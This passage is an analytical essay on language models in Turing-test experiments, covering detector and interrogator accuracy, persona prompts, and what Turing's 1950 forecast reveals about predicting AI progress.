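Even interrogators who know the human witness well may not reliably tell the witness from the machine. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages, and had it compete with the real author. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues served as interrogators, and thirteen (65 per cent) chose correctly. This is again below 70 per cent, but with only twenty rounds the confidence interval runs from about 43 to 82 per cent.

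### Traces that people miss

The results suggest that interrogators who could not spot the machine were overlooking evidence rather than facing a perfect imitation. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave software 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, identified the human in 89 per cent of pairs, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the original interrogators. The better detectors are newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar text in training, which would somewhat inflate their scores.

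The persona prompt fooled Claude as well as people. It lowered Claude's accuracy from 96 to 59 per cent and the interrogators' from 69 to 40 per cent. The accuracy of GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording, hardly changed.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found similar traces in written answers to questions about short stories, with no live conversation. Their 3,824 human interrogators found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise than GPT-4's but still did better than chance. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation was right 98 per cent of the time with GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent with GPT-5.

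### A machine more convincing than people

GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games, which is puzzling because a perfect imitation of a person should win only half. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* concludes that any score well above 50 per cent means the experimenters did something wrong. It also criticises the experiment because interrogators failed to identify even ELIZA as a machine about a quarter of the time.

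Jones and Bergen answer that the interrogator compares each witness with a mental picture of how people and machines behave. A machine can fit the picture of a person better than a real person does, just as some people fit it better than others. Their transcripts support this, since several interrogators chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. The evidence is even clearer in the Finnish games, where Segersven and Henttonen counted 23 occasions on which a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and the judge was right on two of them. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports that people who only read transcripts of other people's games also judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the real people.

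This explanation is convincing, but it counts against calling GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from a person. Interrogators who are right only 27 per cent of the time have detected a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, since reversing every verdict would have made them right 73 per cent of the time. The explanation also implies that the model's score could fall quickly once people learn that machines can be slangy and curt. The games still satisfy Turing's forecast, which concerns only how often the interrogator is right.

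### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. Interrogators mostly based their stated reasons on the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Ignorance was among the more reliable signs of a human, because people expect an AI to know things. Asking for a sonnet or a chess move, as Turing suggested, was a plausible way to identify a machine in 1950. Today a machine can be identified because it answers such questions too well, which is how ChatGPT-4 failed in Restrepo Echavarria's games.

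A harsher reading is that the models won by superficial tricks of spelling and slang. Jones and Bergen accept that style played a part but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because to win half its games a machine must seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This is a fair point about conversation, but it is weaker evidence that the models won through any deeper quality, since many of those people were exchanging small talk for a few minutes and the interrogator had little except style to judge by.

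The baselines are the best evidence that the score does not track intelligence. GPT-4o can write working programs and explain a proof, yet with the minimal prompt it won 21 per cent of its games, about the same as ELIZA's 23 per cent. In the earlier two-party test, with a persona prompt, interrogators judged the same model human about three-quarters of the time.

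## What were Turing's grounds, and what does his forecast show about predicting AI?

Turing admits at the start of the essay's last section, "Learning Machines", that he has "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his forecast. He compares the mind to an atomic pile and then to an onion, and calls these comparisons "recitations tending to produce belief". The rest of his case is some arithmetic about storage and programming, and a proposal for avoiding most of the programming. He thought conjectures were worth publishing anyway, provided nobody mistook them for facts, because they suggest lines of research. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* also describes his view as a conjecture rather than a dogma.

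### Storage and sixty programmers

Turing began with estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, and supposed that people use only a very small fraction of it for higher thinking and most of the rest for visual memories. He therefore said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man, who has few visual memories for the machine to match. For comparison, he put the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ digits.

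He expected little trouble from the hardware. Parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he thought that computers probably did not need to become any faster. The problem was "mainly one of programming". Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits.

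If the programmers take weekends and holidays off, the total falls to about 7.5 × 10⁸, which is close enough for an estimate this rough. Turing added the condition that nothing "went into the wastepaper basket".

Turing assumed fifty years in this calculation and worked out how many programmers the job would need, so it does not explain why he chose the year 2000. With 600 programmers, the same arithmetic gives five years. At most, the calculation shows that fifty years was not an absurd figure, and the essay does not derive the date in any other way.

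By 2000, an ordinary home computer had a hard disk of several gigabytes, dozens of times the 125 megabytes Turing forecast, yet no program came close to playing the imitation game well. That supports his view that programming was the harder problem.

However, the language models that eventually met the forecast were much larger than Turing expected. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they occupy about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 6,500 times his figure. On a logarithmic scale, this is near the middle of the range of brain estimates he started from. He might have come closer if he had not favoured the low end and then divided it by ten.

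A machine may not need to be that large to reach 70 per cent, though. Llama 3.2 1B, which takes up about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits at the same precision, nearly reached that level in the small experiment that paid interrogators for being right. ELIZA, which is far smaller, also came close against online participants. Turing's storage estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of twenty or less, but the experiments cannot settle this because none was designed to find the smallest program that reaches 70 per cent.

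Turing's remark about speed has held up less well. A model of LLaMa's size performs about 8 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, roughly two per parameter, for each word or piece of a word it produces. The Manchester machine would take about 26 years to produce each one, even at a thousand operations a second, a generous estimate of its speed. Programming was a real obstacle, but the method that overcame it also needed engineering advances that Turing thought unnecessary.

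### The child machine

Turing wanted "some more expeditious method" than hiring sixty programmers, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the starting program would be short. He assumed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

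Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it, while mutations are random.

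Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A reward would make it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. But he noted that a teacher who can communicate only through these signals can convey no more information than the number of signals given. A child who had to learn a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in a symbolic language as well. He had already taught a simple child machine a few things, but reported that his method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a success.

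Large language models resemble this proposal more than they resemble a program of a billion digits written by hand. Developers start with a short program and a vast number of randomly set parameters. The model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts the parameters according to the word that follows. This largely avoids the bottleneck Turing worried about, because every word serves as a correction and carries more information than a reward or punishment. Wright (2026) points out that nobody gives these models anything like a dictionary. He quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that such a system ends up with a lot of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people".

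Turing also predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. This is true of language models, and Wright notes that researchers took a while to work out how the models represent the meanings of words.

The education was very different from a child's. Turing imagined a tutor, and perhaps a machine with good sense organs, so that people could point things out to it and name them. Language models learned mostly from text, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Turing was also undecided about how much to build in at the start, and considered giving the child machine a complete system of logical inference, which is nearly the opposite of a blank notebook.

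*Passed the Turing Test* interprets Turing as expecting child machines to learn to deceive an observer naturally, as children do. Language models did learn from text the slang and carelessness that deceive interrogators, but they seldom used them well without a persona prompt. Turing was right about the general method some seventy years before it produced a machine that played his game well. This is the most impressive part of his reasoning, but he could not use it to estimate how long the search for a good child machine would take.

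### Talk of thinking machines

Turing also predicted that by 2000 people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This forecast is harder to score. Some people spoke that way almost at once. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the talk in a review of the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research on AI risk.

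In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a friend's chart of scientists who worked with computers. They ranged from those who considered computers glorified slide rules to those who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking. Philosophers were still divided in 2000, after twenty years of arguing over John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program is not enough for a mind.

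The part of the forecast about "the use of words" has largely come true. People waiting for a slow computer in 2000 commonly said it was thinking, and chatbots now display the word while they work on an answer. But people who use the word this casually are claiming very little about the machine. Anyone who seriously claims that a language model thinks should still expect an argument, even from people who accept that it can pass for human. Educated opinion has moved a long way since 1950, but by 2000 it had not reached the point Turing described, and it still has not.

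### Accumulated work and new insight

Studies of AI prediction also use Turing's forecast as an example. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) opens with it, as an estimate of "a 30% pass rate" by 2000. A page later, the paper describes it as the prediction that an AI "will pass the Turing test by 2000", which is a much bolder claim. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeats both versions.

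Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" is more useful here. Grind is progress that takes a lot of work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Predicted release dates for video games are often optimistic but seldom absurd, even though making a game takes creativity. Insight is progress that depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that was unsolved when they wrote, and mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. They argue that AI is even harder to predict because nobody knows in advance which ideas are missing.

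A forecast based on grind is therefore only as reliable as the argument that grind is enough. Armstrong and Sotala complain that many forecasters skip this argument and predict that AI will arrive when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second.

Turing's calculation is pure grind, since it treats an adult mind as a billion digits that somebody has to write down. It works only if the programmers already know which digits to write. Turing seems to have noticed this weakness, because in the next sentence he dropped the plan. He replaced it with the child machine, which depends on insight, but he kept the same date. Nothing in his essay connects the fifty years to the time needed to discover a good learning method.

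Armstrong and Sotala also draw on research about when experts predict well. Quick feedback helps most, but people who forecast human-level AI get almost none, and Turing, who died in 1954, got none.

### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

To study how people predict AI, Armstrong and Sotala used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It held 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong explains that he reduced each timeline to a single year by taking the midpoint of a range, the year the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median of a group of experts. If somebody predicted only partial AI or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged.

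The most common prediction was that AI was about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their timelines were spread in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that new predictions probably had the same faults as old ones.

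They found little support for the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Turing fits neither pattern, so neither explains his error. He forecast fifty years ahead, at least twice the popular interval, and he would have been 87 or 88 in 2000, well past the age a man born in 1912 could expect to reach.

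The database may or may not include Turing. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, writes that no prediction from before the 1990s looked more than fifty years ahead, which would be consistent with including Turing's forecast, since it looked exactly fifty years ahead. One reader assumed that the earliest dot on the graph was Turing's. If it was, Armstrong's rules would have coded him as predicting human-level AI in 2000, although he predicted only a modest success in a five-minute conversation.

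The comparison between experts and non-experts later proved unsound. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each forecaster reached a date, in which "expert authority" meant an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. Exactly 62 entries had that label. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons only some of the time. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was based on an error.

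When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, 54 per cent of the predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers, 47 per cent for futurists and 13 per cent for everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups look different. People who choose to work on human-level AI may do so because they expect it soon, so the difference does not show who was right.

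The research group AI Impacts also cleaned up the data. It removed duplicates, survey results and entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait as −0.017, which is further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. All six predictions from before 1980 were for AI in less than thirty years, so Turing's fifty-year forecast is apparently not among them. He was more cautious than those early forecasters.

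The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that they are subject to selection bias. A ten-year prediction made in 2000 could have failed by 2012, but a thirty-year one could not, so any collection of failures contains too many short predictions. This objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine Armstrong and Sotala's general advice to put much more uncertainty around any date for AI.

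### Too early or too late?

Turing's date was too early, and people often cite the predictions of AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s as proof that AI forecasts are always too early. Muehlhauser agrees that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing at Bletchley Park, guessed in 1962 that machines would far surpass people by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected the problem of creating AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation.

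But Muehlhauser also finds that people exaggerate the hype. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do, but the same passage says that people would keep an advantage in many jobs. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article was carelessly written, giving Turing's first name as "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty, and 42 per cent later than that, so fifty years would have been an ordinary answer.

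Muehlhauser warns against reading much into the collected predictions, because they come from so few groups. Of the 65 in the edited set, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most, as were the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic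 than most, had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

Neither eighteen months of a boom nor the 1960s can establish a general rule. Todd's forecasters also had an easier task than Turing, because they were predicting the next year or two of systems that already worked and were improving steadily, which is close to grind. Todd says he would have done better by trusting the faster trend that began in 2024. The forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

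Mathematics is the exception, because solving a famous open problem seems to require insight. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The researchers' estimate was about 28 years too late, while Turing's was roughly 25 years too early. Both forecasts concerned something that no system that then existed could do, so the better lesson from Turing's date is that such forecasts can miss by decades in either direction.

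### Kurzweil's bet

Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The evidence for trusting him is mixed. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check predictions he made in 1999, the results were "surprisingly good", but his own assessment of those predictions was very inaccurate.

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him $20,000 that no machine would pass by then. Their terms are much stricter than Turing's forecast. Three judges each question one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings must also place it level with or above at least two of the people.

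None of the experiments in which language models met Turing's forecast used these terms. The Finnish games with GPT-5.2 came closest in length, and their judges did little better than chance. That favours Kurzweil, but those judges had no special training, and a well-prepared judge with two hours could try many more of the tricks that expose language models. The bet runs until the end of 2029.
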